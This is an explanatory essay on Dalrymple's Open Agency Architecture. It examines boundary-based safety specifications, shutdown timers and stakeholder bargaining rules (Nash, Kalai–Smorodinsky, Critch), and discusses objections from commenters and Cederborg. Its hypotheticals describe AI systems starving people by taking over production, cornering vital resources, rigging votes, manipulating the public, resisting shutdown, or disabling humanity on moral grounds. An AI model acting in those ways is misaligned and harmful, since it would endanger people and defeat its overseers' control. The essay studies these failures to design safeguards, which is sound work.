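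More surprisingly, he thought that destroying all of someone's food sources without touching their body would "almost surely not" pierce their boundary. The scoring formula helps explain why. An ordinary model of a person already predicts that someone who has eaten nothing for two months will die. Adding the destroyed food sources to the model does not improve that prediction much, so the violation score stays near 0. Protecting property as well would help a farmer who owns the crops, but not the customers who expected to buy them.

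Dalrymple therefore wrote in the same reply that the safety agenda would need a handful of constructive goals, such as providing clean water and food and keeping the atmosphere hospitable. In the comments on his 2022 post, he had already included in Q a minimum of good things as well as limits on bad ones. For example, everyone should have enough resources for at least their previous standard of living.

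If the minimum protected people's livelihoods, a plan to close a coal mine would fail unless every miner found other work or received compensation. Guaranteeing only food, water and air would permit a world in which everyone lives on rations. The formula for boundaries can't determine where the minimum should fall between these.

The commenter who raised the Hitler example also gave a harder case, in which an AI takes over all production, waits until people have forgotten how to run things for themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everyone dies, though the AI has respected their boundaries throughout. Lakin replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. That reply works only if the AI made such a promise, and it makes the boundary depend on agreements as well as on the flow of information.

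The counterfactual rule can catch this case only if engineers compare the whole plan with a world in which the AI never took over. The difference is then enormous, because people in that world still know how to farm. If engineers instead compare stopping the machines with the AI doing nothing from that day on, they find no difference, because the machines stop when the AI does nothing. The check also has to include a food requirement, because starvation doesn't pierce any boundary.

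The OAA's shutdown timer makes this more pressing. Dalrymple explained under *A list of core AI safety problems* that the reward of a system with such a timer does not depend on what happens after the deadline. This removes a reason to resist shutdown, but also any reason to leave people able to cope afterwards. The hypothesis concerns finite trajectories, so it does not cover a famine that begins the day after the trajectory ends. A specification could address this by requiring that people have adequate food stocks, working farms and enough skilled workers to run them at the deadline.

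An AI could also put people at its mercy without destroying anything. D'Alessandro notes that it might acquire a large share of the resources that civilisation depends on and refuse to sell them at affordable prices. He also points out that the boundaries approach has much in common with libertarian deontology, the tradition that includes Nozick. A familiar objection to that tradition is that somebody could come to own all of a scarce and vital resource without violating anyone's rights. Dalrymple proposed the OAA partly because of a possible disaster of this kind, in which AI systems buy up nearly all the means of production. A rule against crossing boundaries would not prevent this without further rules about resources.

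It is unclear how many further rules would be enough. Commenters quickly found harms that the existing ones miss, such as isolating a person or secretly creating and hurting minds that person would care about. *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) argues from information theory that harm cannot be completely specified if something outside the specification determines what counts as harm. Dalrymple needs only a specification whose omissions are survivable, so Young's argument does not refute the hypothesis, but it does make it harder to be confident that the omissions are minor.

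### Persuasion

In a comment on the August 2023 list, the computer scientist Wei Dai described a possible catastrophe in which "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane". Memetic warfare means attacking people with ideas and messages. Dai thought ruling this out might be as hard as specifying human values in full. To check whether an AI's argument is leading people astray, someone needs to know what counts as astray, and that requires an account of either what people really value or what good philosophical reasoning is.

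Dalrymple replied that the OAA avoids the accidental version of this problem. The superintelligent system offers only one kind of argument, a proof that its proposed plan satisfies the specification. Any argument about what ought to happen takes place earlier, while people are drafting the specification with the help of AI assistants that are no smarter than humans. This is a good answer to the worry that the planner will talk its overseers into something, but it doesn't rule out a plan that interferes with the public's beliefs.

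Dalrymple relied on two other parts of the design for that. One is a penalty for departing from the status quo, meaning the course the world would take if no powerful AI acted. On its own, this penalty could encourage the AI to control people. Suppose a town is about to vote on a dam and the AI's model predicts a yes. The AI can make sure the world stays on the predicted course by rigging the vote.

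The other part removes this incentive by making the model largely agnostic about human behaviour. If left alone, the town would vote yes under some distributions in the credal set and no under others. Rigging a yes causes a departure from the status quo wherever the town would have voted no, while leaving the vote alone never causes one. An AI that tries to limit the worst case will therefore not interfere.

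This works well for a vote that has nothing to do with the AI's task. But Dai asked how Dalrymple would define divergence, since anything useful the AI does will have butterfly effects on the future. Dai could not see how the system would permit those effects and still forbid propaganda. Dalrymple did not answer in that thread. Another commenter suggested that propaganda might be unnecessary, because the OAA already requires global agreement to follow its plans. That removes one motive for propaganda but leaves divergence undefined.

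Agnosticism about people also makes some plans impossible to prove safe. If the model allows residents to ignore any evacuation order, no proof can show that a plan relying on evacuation will keep them safe. Dalrymple also acknowledged that someone could misuse the system by replacing the agnostic model with a detailed one of how human nervous systems respond to language. The resulting plan would probably include persuasion. He left that danger to the governance of computing power, so the specification does not protect against it.

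Boundaries don't help much against psychological harm. In his replies to the test cases, Dalrymple said that offering someone a bad deal to take advantage of an advertisement they had just seen was definitely not a boundary violation. Showing them the advertisement might be a violation if its effect went beyond ordinary human interaction, though he added that ordinary advertising is already "pretty bad". He called this a weak point of the concept and asked for more criteria to guard against such harm.

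His simplest suggestion was to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Supervisory AIs of about human ability would reject any action that they could interpret as a meaningful message. This would block much manipulation, but physical actions can carry messages too. For example, cutting off one district's electricity the day after it votes the wrong way is a clear threat. The ban could also block messages that people need to hear, such as a flood siren.

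He also mentioned an existing criterion for deception, which would require modelling mental states as beliefs about the world. But D'Alessandro observes that a superhumanly persuasive AI could presumably convince people without deceiving them. He also argues that it is hard to draw a principled line between manipulation and rational persuasion that uses great skill and close knowledge of the audience. So a ban on deception would leave much of Dai's problem unsolved.

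### Whether an AI with moral rules would be safe

D'Alessandro mainly argues against the hope that an AI will be safe if it follows deontological morality, which judges actions by duties and prohibitions and not just by their results. Many versions give much more weight to causing harm than to providing benefits. He shows how this can lead to the disturbing conclusion that having children is wrong unless most lives are overwhelmingly good. Having a child creates someone who will suffer as well as enjoy life, and the conclusion follows if causing suffering counts as harming and harming is permissible only when the benefits are dramatically greater.

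An AI that accepted this argument might still refuse to kill anyone, because its duties concern its own actions, not how many children other people have. But D'Alessandro points out that it might expect people to use it to create vast numbers of new beings, perhaps 10²³ or more. If it wanted to minimise its own future wrongs, disabling the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now would seem a small wrong by comparison.

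Most of this does not carry over to the OAA. Conceiving a child does not violate any existing person's boundary, and a checker that rejects every plan with a serious violation does not trade present violations off against future ones. The night watchman is more vulnerable, because adding a citizen can lower the minimum score but never raise it. Killing people would produce a very low score, but persuading them not to have children might not affect it. D'Alessandro considers this kind of voluntary extinction a real danger if an AI is persuasive enough. A time limit of weeks would largely prevent it, since a population without children takes about a century to die out, but the night watchman has no obvious time limit.

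D'Alessandro also discusses Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill's "paralysis argument", which is close to Dai's point about butterfly effects. Almost anything a person does slightly shifts when other people conceive children, which affects which children exist and what harms follow. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, the safest course is to do as little as possible. An AI that reroutes traffic changes who dies on the roads, even if fewer people die overall. The person-by-person rule would reject nearly every plan if it were applied to actual outcomes.

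D'Alessandro endorses the philosopher Charlotte Unruh's reply that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the behaviour does not increase anyone's risk of harm beforehand. On this view, the traffic plan is acceptable if it raises nobody's chance of dying, regardless of who later dies. This fits the OAA, whose certificates already use probabilities.

D'Alessandro argues that developers can't make just any moral theory safe by adding a few absolute prohibitions, because these give no guidance when every option breaks one of them. An AI might, for example, have to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction. Before the OAA's first deployment, deploying nothing avoids this problem. But if people already depend on an earlier plan for their food, deploying nothing when that plan's timer runs out could cause a famine.

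## How would a bargain among stakeholders choose the plan?

A safety specification only rules plans out, so several plans may pass it, and stakeholders will want different ones. To pick one, the bargaining solver needs a number for how much each stakeholder values each plan and a rule for turning those numbers into a choice.

### From goals to numbers

Suppose three parties on a low-lying coast need a flood defence. Port is a harbour company, Farms is a group of landowners up the river, and Household is a family living between them. They can build a sea wall or dig a reservoir upstream, but they get neither unless they agree.

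In an annex to the explainer by Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple says that each stakeholder would supply its own goals and perhaps its own world-model. Port might score a trajectory by how many days the docks stay open, and Farms by the harvest. A training run needs a single score to maximise, so developers give each party's score a weight and train a policy on the weighted sum. Repeating this with other weights produces a collection of policies, some better for Port and some better for Farms. The solver then calculates what each party can expect from each policy. Say it finds these gains:

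| Plan | Port | Farms | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Reservoir | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each party's numbers are on its own scale, so Port's 8 is not necessarily a bigger benefit than Farms' 6.

Training under many weightings has a mathematical justification. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that if the parties can also choose lotteries between policies, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. With a weight of w on Port and 1 − w on Farms, Wall scores 2 + 6w and Reservoir scores 6 − 4w, leaving out Household, which adds the same amount to both. Training therefore produces Wall if w is above 0.4 and Reservoir if it is below.

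This finds the candidates but does not choose between them, because both plans are Pareto-optimal. A policy that serves one player and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal, but Critch remarks that two nations would be unlikely to agree on it.

### Nash's solution

Dalrymple's choice in *A list of core AI safety problems* is the Nash bargaining solution. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two highly rational people who are equally good at bargaining and know each other's preferences. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. A survey by Kıbrıs (2008), *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the conditions for any number of parties:

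1. Pareto optimality: the same condition that Dalrymple set for the solver in 2022.
2. Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they all get the same.
3. Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of a party's utility does not change the agreement.
4. Contraction independence: if some options disappear but the agreed one remains, the parties keep to it.

The rule is to choose the available payoffs x₁, …, xₙ that maximise

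(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ),

where dᵢ is what party i gets at the disagreement point, and no party may end up with less than that. The disagreement point here is zero for everyone, though what it should be in a real bargain is disputed.

The product of the gains is 16 for Wall and 12 for Reservoir, so if the parties had to pick a single plan, they would pick Wall and Farms would gain only 2. A lottery between the two plans can give a higher product. If Wall has probability p, Port expects a gain of 2 + 6p, Farms expects 6 − 4p and Household still gets 1. The product (2 + 6p)(6 − 4p) peaks at about 20.2 when p = 7/12, where Port expects 5.5, Farms about 3.67 and Household 1.

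Nash's conditions can't always be met without lotteries. Suppose Reservoir gave Port 2 and Farms 8, the reverse of Wall. Symmetry would then require equal gains, which neither plan provides. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the plans gives each party an expected gain of 5 and raises the product of their gains from 16 to 25. Lotteries also guarantee a single answer, because if two different sets of payoffs tied for the highest product, a coin toss between them would have a higher product than either. Nash accepted that a fair bargain might consist of drawing lots to decide who gains.

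Such a bargain is fair only before the draw. Afterwards Farms has either 6 or 2, and whoever loses has a motive to claim that somebody rigged the draw, so the random numbers have to be publicly verifiable. Dalrymple suggested drand, a service that publishes such numbers. The parties could agree that a number below 0.5833 means Wall, and then wait for drand to publish the next one.

More training can't replace this step. At a weight of exactly 0.4 on Port, both plans and every lottery between them tie, while at any other weight one of the plans is the single best option. Critch lists this among the limitations of his method and suggests adjusting the utilities very slightly, which makes them slightly less accurate but gives each weighting a single best policy.

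Scale invariance means that a party gains nothing by inflating all its utilities by the same factor. If Port multiplies its utilities by 100, the product becomes 100 times larger for every p and still peaks at 7/12. A rule that chose the plan with the largest total gain would be easy to manipulate. It would choose Wall over Reservoir by 11 to 9, but if Farms tripled its utilities, Reservoir would win by 21 to 15.

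Nash's proof also relies on rescaling. We can leave out Household because its gain never changes. If we divide Port's gains by 5.5 and Farms' by 3.67, the Nash lottery gives each of them 1. Wall and Reservoir each give them a total of 2, so no lottery between the plans can exceed that total. We can then add options to make a larger, symmetrical problem in which 2 is still the highest possible total. Pareto optimality and symmetry require that each gets 1 in this larger problem. Since that outcome is also available in the original problem, contraction independence requires it there too.

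The solution is not entirely neutral among stakeholders. Household has no influence on the choice, because its factor of 1 is the same for every p. Cautious stakeholders also tend to do worse. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff that the candidate wants to be high. If both are indifferent to risk, the Nash solution is halfway between their ideal tariffs. If the candidate is instead risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the tariff, the solution is only a third of the way from the European Union's ideal to the candidate's. People who would be badly hurt by a loss are often risk-averse, so a bargain of this kind may favour those who are already secure.

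The symmetry condition assumes equal bargaining power. Without it, each party's gain can be raised to an exponent that reflects its power. If Port counts twice as much as Farms, the solver maximises (2 + 6p)²(6 − 4p). The chance of Wall rises to 8/9 and Farms' expected gain falls to 2.44. Nash's theorem does not determine who should get high bargaining power. Dalrymple acknowledged that the OAA would have to say something substantive about this, and mentioned citizens' assemblies and elected representatives.

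### The Kalai–Smorodinsky alternative

Contraction independence is the most controversial of Nash's conditions. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced it with the condition that new opportunities must not hurt a party if they leave the other party's best possible result unchanged. This gives a different two-party solution.

Nash's solution can fail this test. Suppose engineers redesign the wall so that it gives Farms 3.5 instead of 2, while Port still gets 8. The highest product now comes from building the wall for certain, so Farms gets 3.5, less than the 3.67 it expected before, even though the redesign improved one of its options. If Farms foresaw this, it would have a reason to keep the better design out of the search.

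The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get from any agreement acceptable to everyone. That maximum is 8 for Port and 6 for Farms. The fractions are equal when Wall has a probability of 9/17, or about 0.53. Port then expects 5.18 and Farms 3.88, each about 65 per cent of its maximum. After the redesign, Farms expects 4.39, so it gains from the better wall.

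With three parties, this rule can be wasteful. Read literally, it also gives Household 65 per cent of its maximum, even though Household could get its full maximum without making anyone else worse off. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) extends the rule to avoid this waste. The extended rule raises the lowest fraction as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on, so Household gets its full maximum.

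The two rules give similar answers here, and each has an advantage for the OAA. When an AI system keeps inventing better plans, it is more important that improvements don't hurt the people they should help, which favours the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. But the OAA rejects many plans on safety grounds, which favours Nash's rule. Removing a plan that was not part of the bargain changes nothing under Nash's rule, provided the disagreement point stays the same, but it can change the result under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule if that plan offered some party its best outcome.

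### When stakeholders disagree about the world

So far the parties have agreed about what each plan would do, but Dalrymple's list also allows them to submit different world-models. Critch showed that merging these into a single forecast and then maximising a fixed weighted sum of utilities can leave every party worse off by its own estimate.

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot with fixed weights can't follow this policy, since the colour has no effect on anyone's utility.

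Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal policy has to let the weights change. At each step, it maximises a sum in which party j's expected utility, calculated from j's own beliefs, has a weight proportional to

wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations so far, given the actions taken).

Here wⱼ is j's starting weight, and Pⱼ is the probability, under j's model, of what the machine has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 3.

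The calculation resembles Bayesian updating, in which people shift their confidence towards the theory that predicted the evidence better, but here the party that predicted better also gains more influence over the goals. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, show that a planner can find such a policy by solving an ordinary single-goal problem. The planner acts as though a hidden coin toss had decided at the start which party's beliefs and goals were correct. They built a simple agent that works this way and watched it settle bets in a small simulated environment.

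The same thing can happen with the flood defences. Suppose Port's model gives an 80 per cent chance that the next flood will come from the sea and a 20 per cent chance that it will come from the river, while Farms' model gives 40 and 60 per cent. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that waiting for that flood causes no loss and doesn't change the value of either plan. The parties could then agree to build Wall after a sea flood and Reservoir after a river flood. Port expects 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, and Farms expects 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.4. Both prefer this to the lottery, where their expected values were 5.5 and 3.67.

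But at least one of them is wrong about the odds. If the true chance of a sea flood is 60 per cent, the agreement gives Port 5.6 and Farms 3.6 on average, almost the same as the lottery would have given them. The extra gains exist only in the parties' expectations, which may still help them reach a deal but don't provide additional flood protection.

The shift in power can be drastic. Each sea flood doubles Port's weight relative to Farms', because Port's model gave the flood twice the probability that Farms' model did. Suppose Port starts with 40 per cent of the weight and Farms with 60, and both models treat floods as independent. After five sea floods, Farms has less than 5 per cent. The new weights apply to every decision the policy has yet to make, including ones unrelated to flooding. A party whose model gave zero probability to something that then happens loses all its weight permanently.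 A stakeholder who submits a careless world-model therefore risks its say over everything else, and Household is unlikely to have forecasters as good as Port's.

Critch assumes that the parties know one another's beliefs and have already learned what they can from them. The OAA's record of where stakeholders have agreed to disagree would fit this assumption. But if Farms has river measurements that Port has never seen, Port should want to see them before betting. Critch suggests that a party might give up some of its weight in exchange for that information, but leaves the procedure for future work.

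His theorem also assumes that each party has a single probability distribution, whereas the OAA's models use credal sets. If Farms puts the chance of a sea flood anywhere between 30 and 50 per cent, the formula doesn't determine how much weight Farms should lose after one. Credal sets also make lotteries harder to value. Suppose the wall is worth 6 to Farms in a decade of sea floods and nothing in a decade of river floods, the reverse is true of the reservoir, and Farms has no idea which kind of decade to expect. If Farms judges each plan by its worst case, both are worth 0, but a coin toss between them has an expected value of 3 in either kind of decade. The solver would therefore have to evaluate each lottery directly, because averaging the values of the two plans would give 0.

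Parties that lose out may also abandon the deal. Critch and Russell (2017) note in *Servant of Many Masters* that such agreements might make negotiations more successful, provided the parties remain willing to uphold them after the implicit bets are settled. The OAA's shutdown timer gives a disappointed party a natural moment to back out. Short timers would therefore limit the size of the bets the parties can credibly make.

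### Why Dalrymple wants a bargain

Dalrymple gives an ethical reason and a practical one. The ethical reason is the obligation to seek fair Pareto improvements for all citizens. His August 2023 list adds that these should be improvements both in people's own judgment and "from a depersonalized well-being perspective". A bet between mistaken parties can meet the first standard without meeting the second. Port and Farms each expect to be better off with their bet, but an observer who knew the true odds would see almost no improvement. Critch's theorem concerns only the parties' own expectations, so a solver built on it would need a further check to meet Dalrymple's second standard.

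The practical reason for a bargain is that the project needs many people to cooperate. Dalrymple wrote that engineers and governments have to feel good about their work and be able to work together without hiding their goals. In the annex to the explainer, he argued that decision-makers will be more willing to join a coalition than to race one another if they can see that the result will be better for everyone than the status quo. He also hoped that a bargain would make regulation a matter of fairness and public benefit as well as safety. Critch and Russell developed their theorem partly out of a similar concern. They feared that if two nations could not agree on a policy for a shared AI system, each would build its own, and both would have less time to make their systems safe.

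Dalrymple's argument depends on decision-makers believing that even the winner of a race would face a real chance of existential catastrophe, because a government that expects to win safely has much less reason to share control. He was more optimistic than some that many decision-makers already saw this danger and that others would come to see it.

The practical argument also covers fewer people than the ethical one. Port and Farms could perhaps each leave and build something alone, so a coalition has to offer them enough to stay. Household can't, so a coalition could hold together without offering it anything. Kolly and Segerie list the choice of stakeholders among their main criticisms of the plan. They ask whether the parties would be countries, religions, companies or generations, possibly including people not yet born, and how much weight each would have.

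## What happens if the stakeholders do not agree?

So far, the assumption has been that Port, Farms and Household each gain 0 without a deal. It affects the bargain as much as the rule for sharing the gains does. Suppose Port could build a smaller wall on its own land, worth 4 to Port and nothing to the others. The disagreement point is then (4, 0, 0), and the Nash solution gives Wall a probability of 11/12 instead of 7/12. Port's expected gain rises from 5.5 to 7.5 and Farms' falls from 3.67 to 2.33, although Wall and Reservoir are worth the same to each stakeholder as before.

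Port does better still if the smaller wall would push floodwater onto the farms and leave them 3 worse off. The solution is then to build Wall for certain, which gives Port 8 and Farms 2. Port doesn't have to flood the farms to get this result, as long as Farms believes that it would. Sebenius notes in *BATNAs in Negotiation* that game theorists also call the disagreement point a "threat" point.

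### Three possible baselines

The solver can't calculate a bargain until somebody defines what happens if the stakeholders don't agree. The simplest candidate is a world without superintelligence, which in the original example is (0, 0, 0). This could mean a world where nobody builds a superintelligence, or one where only this project holds back. In the second case, if a rogue AI would probably kill everyone, almost any plan that keeps people alive is an improvement, even one that leaves them much worse off than they are today.

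In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, Dalrymple chose a different baseline, the random dictator. If talks fail, a lottery picks one stakeholder, who chooses the plan alone. Port would choose Wall and Farms would choose Reservoir. Household likes both equally, so we assume it would toss a coin. Wall and Reservoir then have equal odds, and the parties expect (5, 4, 1). No other lottery between the two plans is better for one party without being worse for another, so the bargain stays at (5, 4, 1).

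Dalrymple wrote that bargaining from this baseline balances fairness and Pareto optimality. Each stakeholder has the same chance of becoming dictator, but a dictator has no reason to look for a compromise. Suppose engineers find a third plan, a low wall with a small reservoir, that gives Port 6, Farms 5 and Household 1. Neither Port nor Farms would choose it as dictator, but both prefer it to the lottery, so the bargain selects it. Bargaining from (0, 0, 0) leads to the same plan, so the baseline matters most when there is no good compromise.

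The third candidate is a state in which everyone's boundaries are respected. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, points out that standard bargaining solutions treat the disagreement point as fixed, though people can often change it during the talks. If somebody makes an unacceptable threat in a business negotiation, for example, the other side may go to the police instead of going home. Nash wrote about this limitation in 1953. Treating the disagreement point as fixed makes sense only if something protects it, and for many people that protection is a home where others leave them alone.

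Critch suggests looking for such protection in three places. A boundary may be physically strong enough to retreat behind. If not, a social convention may protect it. Failing that, the parties might have agreed behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew which position they would occupy, to respect one another's boundaries.

In the flood example, this baseline would let Port build on its own land but not flood the farms:

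| If there is no agreement | Chance of Wall | Port | Farms | Household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds anything | 0.58 | 5.5 | 3.67 | 1 |
| A random dictator chooses | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Port builds on its own land and floods nobody | 0.92 | 7.5 | 2.33 | 1 |
| Port builds on its own land and floods the farms | 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

Respecting boundaries removes the reward for threatening a flood. A commenter under *What technical topics could help with boundaries membranes* hoped that it might also resolve commitment races, in which each party rushes to commit to a threat before the others do. But a boundary baseline protects whatever people already have, so Port still benefits from owning the shore, and a bargain that starts from this baseline will tend to favour those with the most.

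Powerful parties may also ignore the official baseline. One commenter under *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* argued that states with large militaries will accept a proposal only if it is better for them than acting without a deal. If Port could get 6 by building alone, it would have no reason to accept the 5 it gets from the random-dictator bargain.

### Cederborg's objection

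Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals would be dangerous to give a powerful AI, objected to the random dictator in a comment on Dalrymple's list. Some people sincerely believe that heretics deserve eternal torture. If the lottery might put one of them in charge of a superintelligence, everyone else has to fear the worst treatment the AI could devise. A tiny number of fanatics could therefore obtain terrible concessions in return for not asking for that treatment.

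Cederborg had already made this objection to a version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in which people's delegates negotiate from a random-dictator baseline. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed CEV, agreed. He wrote in a note added to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* in 2023 that if 1 per cent of people want to create hell for everybody else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, that 1 per cent can take the entire future.

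Suppose one person in a group of 100 is a fanatic. The other 99 value heaven at 1, getting nothing at 0 and hell at −100. The lottery's expected value to each of them is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, so they would rather give the fanatic everything than hold the lottery.

That is the most they would concede, and the Nash solution doesn't take them that far. Suppose the fanatic gets a share s of the world's resources for harmless purposes and values this at s, while each of the others values the result at 1 − s. Suppose too that the fanatic values hell for the others at 1, the same as having all the resources. If hell is H times as bad as heaven is good, the solution is

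s = 0.01 + 0.0001 × H.

A fanatic who would take everything but hurt nobody has H = 0 and gets 1 per cent of the future. The share is 2 per cent when H is 100, which is Yudkowsky's figure, 11 per cent when H is 1,000, and the whole future when H is 9,900. So Nash's rule makes the problem much milder at Yudkowsky's figure, but the fanatic still gets more by wanting to do worse things. A superintelligence might be capable of very large values of H.

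Dalrymple replied that the random dictator could only choose among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. Torturing heretics makes them worse off than they would be in that world, so no dictator could order it. In the example with 100 people, if a world without superintelligence is worth 0 to everyone, the fanatic can't threaten anything worse than 0 and gets 1 per cent again.

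Dalrymple's proposal therefore has two baselines. The world without superintelligence determines which plans are allowed, and the random dictator then provides the disagreement point for choosing among them. In the flood example, both plans make everyone better off than no deal, so the result is still (5, 4, 1).

Cederborg accepted that this was an important difference, but answered that there might be no Pareto improvements left to choose from. He imagined two fanatics, Gregg and Jeff, who disagree about who is a heretic. Between them, they consider everyone a heretic, including each other. His argument rests on four assumptions:

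1. Coverage: Gregg or Jeff regards each person as a heretic.
2. Hostility: each fanatic counts any improvement in a heretic's life as a loss.
3. No compensation: nothing else in a plan can make up for that loss.
4. Unanimity: a plan must leave every person, including Gregg and Jeff, at least as well off by their own judgement as they would be without superintelligence.

Suppose some plan is a Pareto improvement. Then it makes at least one person better off, say Ann. By coverage, Gregg or Jeff considers Ann a heretic. If Gregg does, then by hostility and no compensation he is worse off under the plan than in a world without superintelligence, so the plan fails unanimity and is not a Pareto improvement. The same reasoning applies if Jeff considers Ann a heretic, or if the person who benefits is one of the two fanatics, so no Pareto improvement exists.

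The argument is valid, so any reply has to reject an assumption. Coverage is the easiest assumption to meet in a large population, since many fanatics with short lists of enemies would satisfy it as well as two with long lists. Hostility also seems common enough. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in which 11 to 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, gave the same three answers. They agreed that people should create hell if it doesn't exist, to punish evil people forever, chose "forever" when asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it.

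The survey provides less support for the assumption that no compensation would be accepted, since someone who wants evil people in hell might still accept an offer that leaves them out of it. One commenter on Cederborg's earlier post argued that true fanatics are rare, so their votes would count for little, and guessed that nobody would still want eternal torture after careful reflection. Their rarity would limit their influence if votes were weighed against one another, but if the decision must be unanimous, two such people are enough to prevent agreement.

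Gregg can also object to the AI itself. Cederborg describes him as unwilling to tolerate an AI that neglects its duty to punish heretics, whatever else it does. A single fanatic and a single heretic are then enough to prevent agreement, because Gregg rejects any AI that spares Ann and Ann rejects any AI that hurts her. Cederborg argues that a veil of ignorance wouldn't help Critch's baseline either, because people like Gregg and Jeff would not agree to it. They might if the veil also hid their religion, but then somebody would have to decide which convictions it should hide.

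Dalrymple did not answer this rejoinder in the thread. If he kept a strict Pareto test, the OAA would deploy nothing. Deploying nothing would be safe only if the world is safe without the OAA, and Dalrymple proposed the OAA because he thinks it isn't.

His list does allow plans that fall short of fair Pareto improvements, because it asks for plans "as close as possible" to them. But then people need a way to measure closeness. A plan that upsets only Gregg and Jeff is almost perfect if they count the people who lose out, but it may be one of the worst plans available if they measure how strongly people object.

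### Paying fanatics or outvoting them

Side payments would help if the fanatics have a price. Suppose the improvement in everybody else's life costs Gregg and Jeff L units each, and that each also loses k units for every unit the other receives. If Gregg receives g and Jeff receives j, both are satisfied only when

g ≥ L + k × j and j ≥ L + k × g.

This is possible only if k is less than 1, in which case equal payments of L/(1 − k) are just enough. With k = 0.5, each fanatic needs 2L, and with k = 0.9, each needs 10L. If k is 1 or more, every payment that pleases Gregg angers Jeff at least as much, so no amount of money will satisfy both.

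Even payments that work have a serious drawback. Cederborg points out that when people are willing to drop a demand for punishment in return for a bonus, the more hateful they are, the larger the bonus they get. People would also have a reason to exaggerate their hatred. Fanatics may refuse to trade at all. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes them as seeing compromise as betrayal.

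Commenters on Critch's post disagreed about whether payments could work at this scale. One argued that payments require only something like money, in amounts small enough that each extra unit is worth about the same to the recipient. Another replied that the amounts would be far too large for that in the most important negotiations, such as deciding what to do with the universe.

Stakeholders could drop unanimity instead, so that Gregg and Jeff lose the vote. Cederborg examines the danger of this in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025). Under many voting rules, an option that would beat every other option head-to-head always wins. If 51 per cent of people agree on everything and would mildly like the AI to hurt the other 49 per cent, an AI that follows such a rule will hurt them. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cares will not risk a civil war to oppress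 a large minority, but a sufficiently powerful AI could remove that risk.

The OAA already departs from unanimity in one place. In Dalrymple's 2022 post, a weighted majority decides whether to deploy a plan. The boundary constraint should prevent the majority from having the minority tortured, but the majority could still keep nearly all the benefits. For example, Port could promise Household a small payment for its vote, build Wall, and keep almost everything else.

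### Leaving out hostile preferences

Hostility is a problem even when it isn't extreme enough to block every plan. Suppose Farms resents Port and loses half a unit of utility for each unit Port gains. Wall is now worth 2 − 4 = −2 to Farms, and Reservoir is worth 6 − 1 = 5. With bargaining from (0, 0, 0), the chance of Wall under the Nash solution falls from 0.58 to 0.19. The resentment therefore lowers Port's expected gain from 5.5 to 3.14 and raises Farms' expected gain, not counting the utility lost to resentment, from 3.67 to 5.24.

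In 1977, the economist John Harsanyi argued that utilitarian calculations should exclude clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice. A sadist's other interests would still count. Applying this rule to the bargain would remove Farms' resentment and restore the original result. It would also remove Gregg's objection to Ann's recovery from an illness, which is enough to defeat the proof.

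The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a wider distinction in *Taking Rights Seriously*, also from 1977, between personal preferences about what someone gets for themselves and external preferences about what other people get. Dworkin worried that counting external preferences makes one person's share depend on how much others like or respect them. If people who never swim support a new pool because they admire swimmers, the swimmers' wishes in effect count twice.

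Leaving out all external preferences is easier to apply than Harsanyi's rule, because nobody has to judge whether a preference is malicious. But it also leaves out kind preferences, such as a parent's hopes for a child or an altruist's concern for strangers. Harsanyi's rule counts these, but somebody has to decide whether wanting a murderer in prison is malice or justice.

Cederborg would instead give each person influence over how the AI treats other people's preferences about them. In a comment on his CEV post, he sketched a rule under which the AI would count a preference about an imagined person, Steve, only if it shows concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of counting it. This rule would still count most kind preferences, but it would let Ann block Gregg's wish to hurt her. Cederborg considers some influence of this kind necessary for safety but far from sufficient, and he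 accepts that many borderline cases would be decided arbitrarily.

In some important cases, it is unclear whom a preference is about. Household's wish that Port stop dumping mud in the river could be about Household's water, or it could be about Port's behaviour, in which case Port can block it. If Jeff believes that torture saves souls, he could describe his demand as concern for Steve's well-being. When Gregg says that he doesn't want an unethical AI to run the world, he doesn't mention Ann. Cederborg thinks his rule would solve the problem of Gregg and Jeff, but it does so only if "about Ann" covers Gregg's objection to an AI that spares her.

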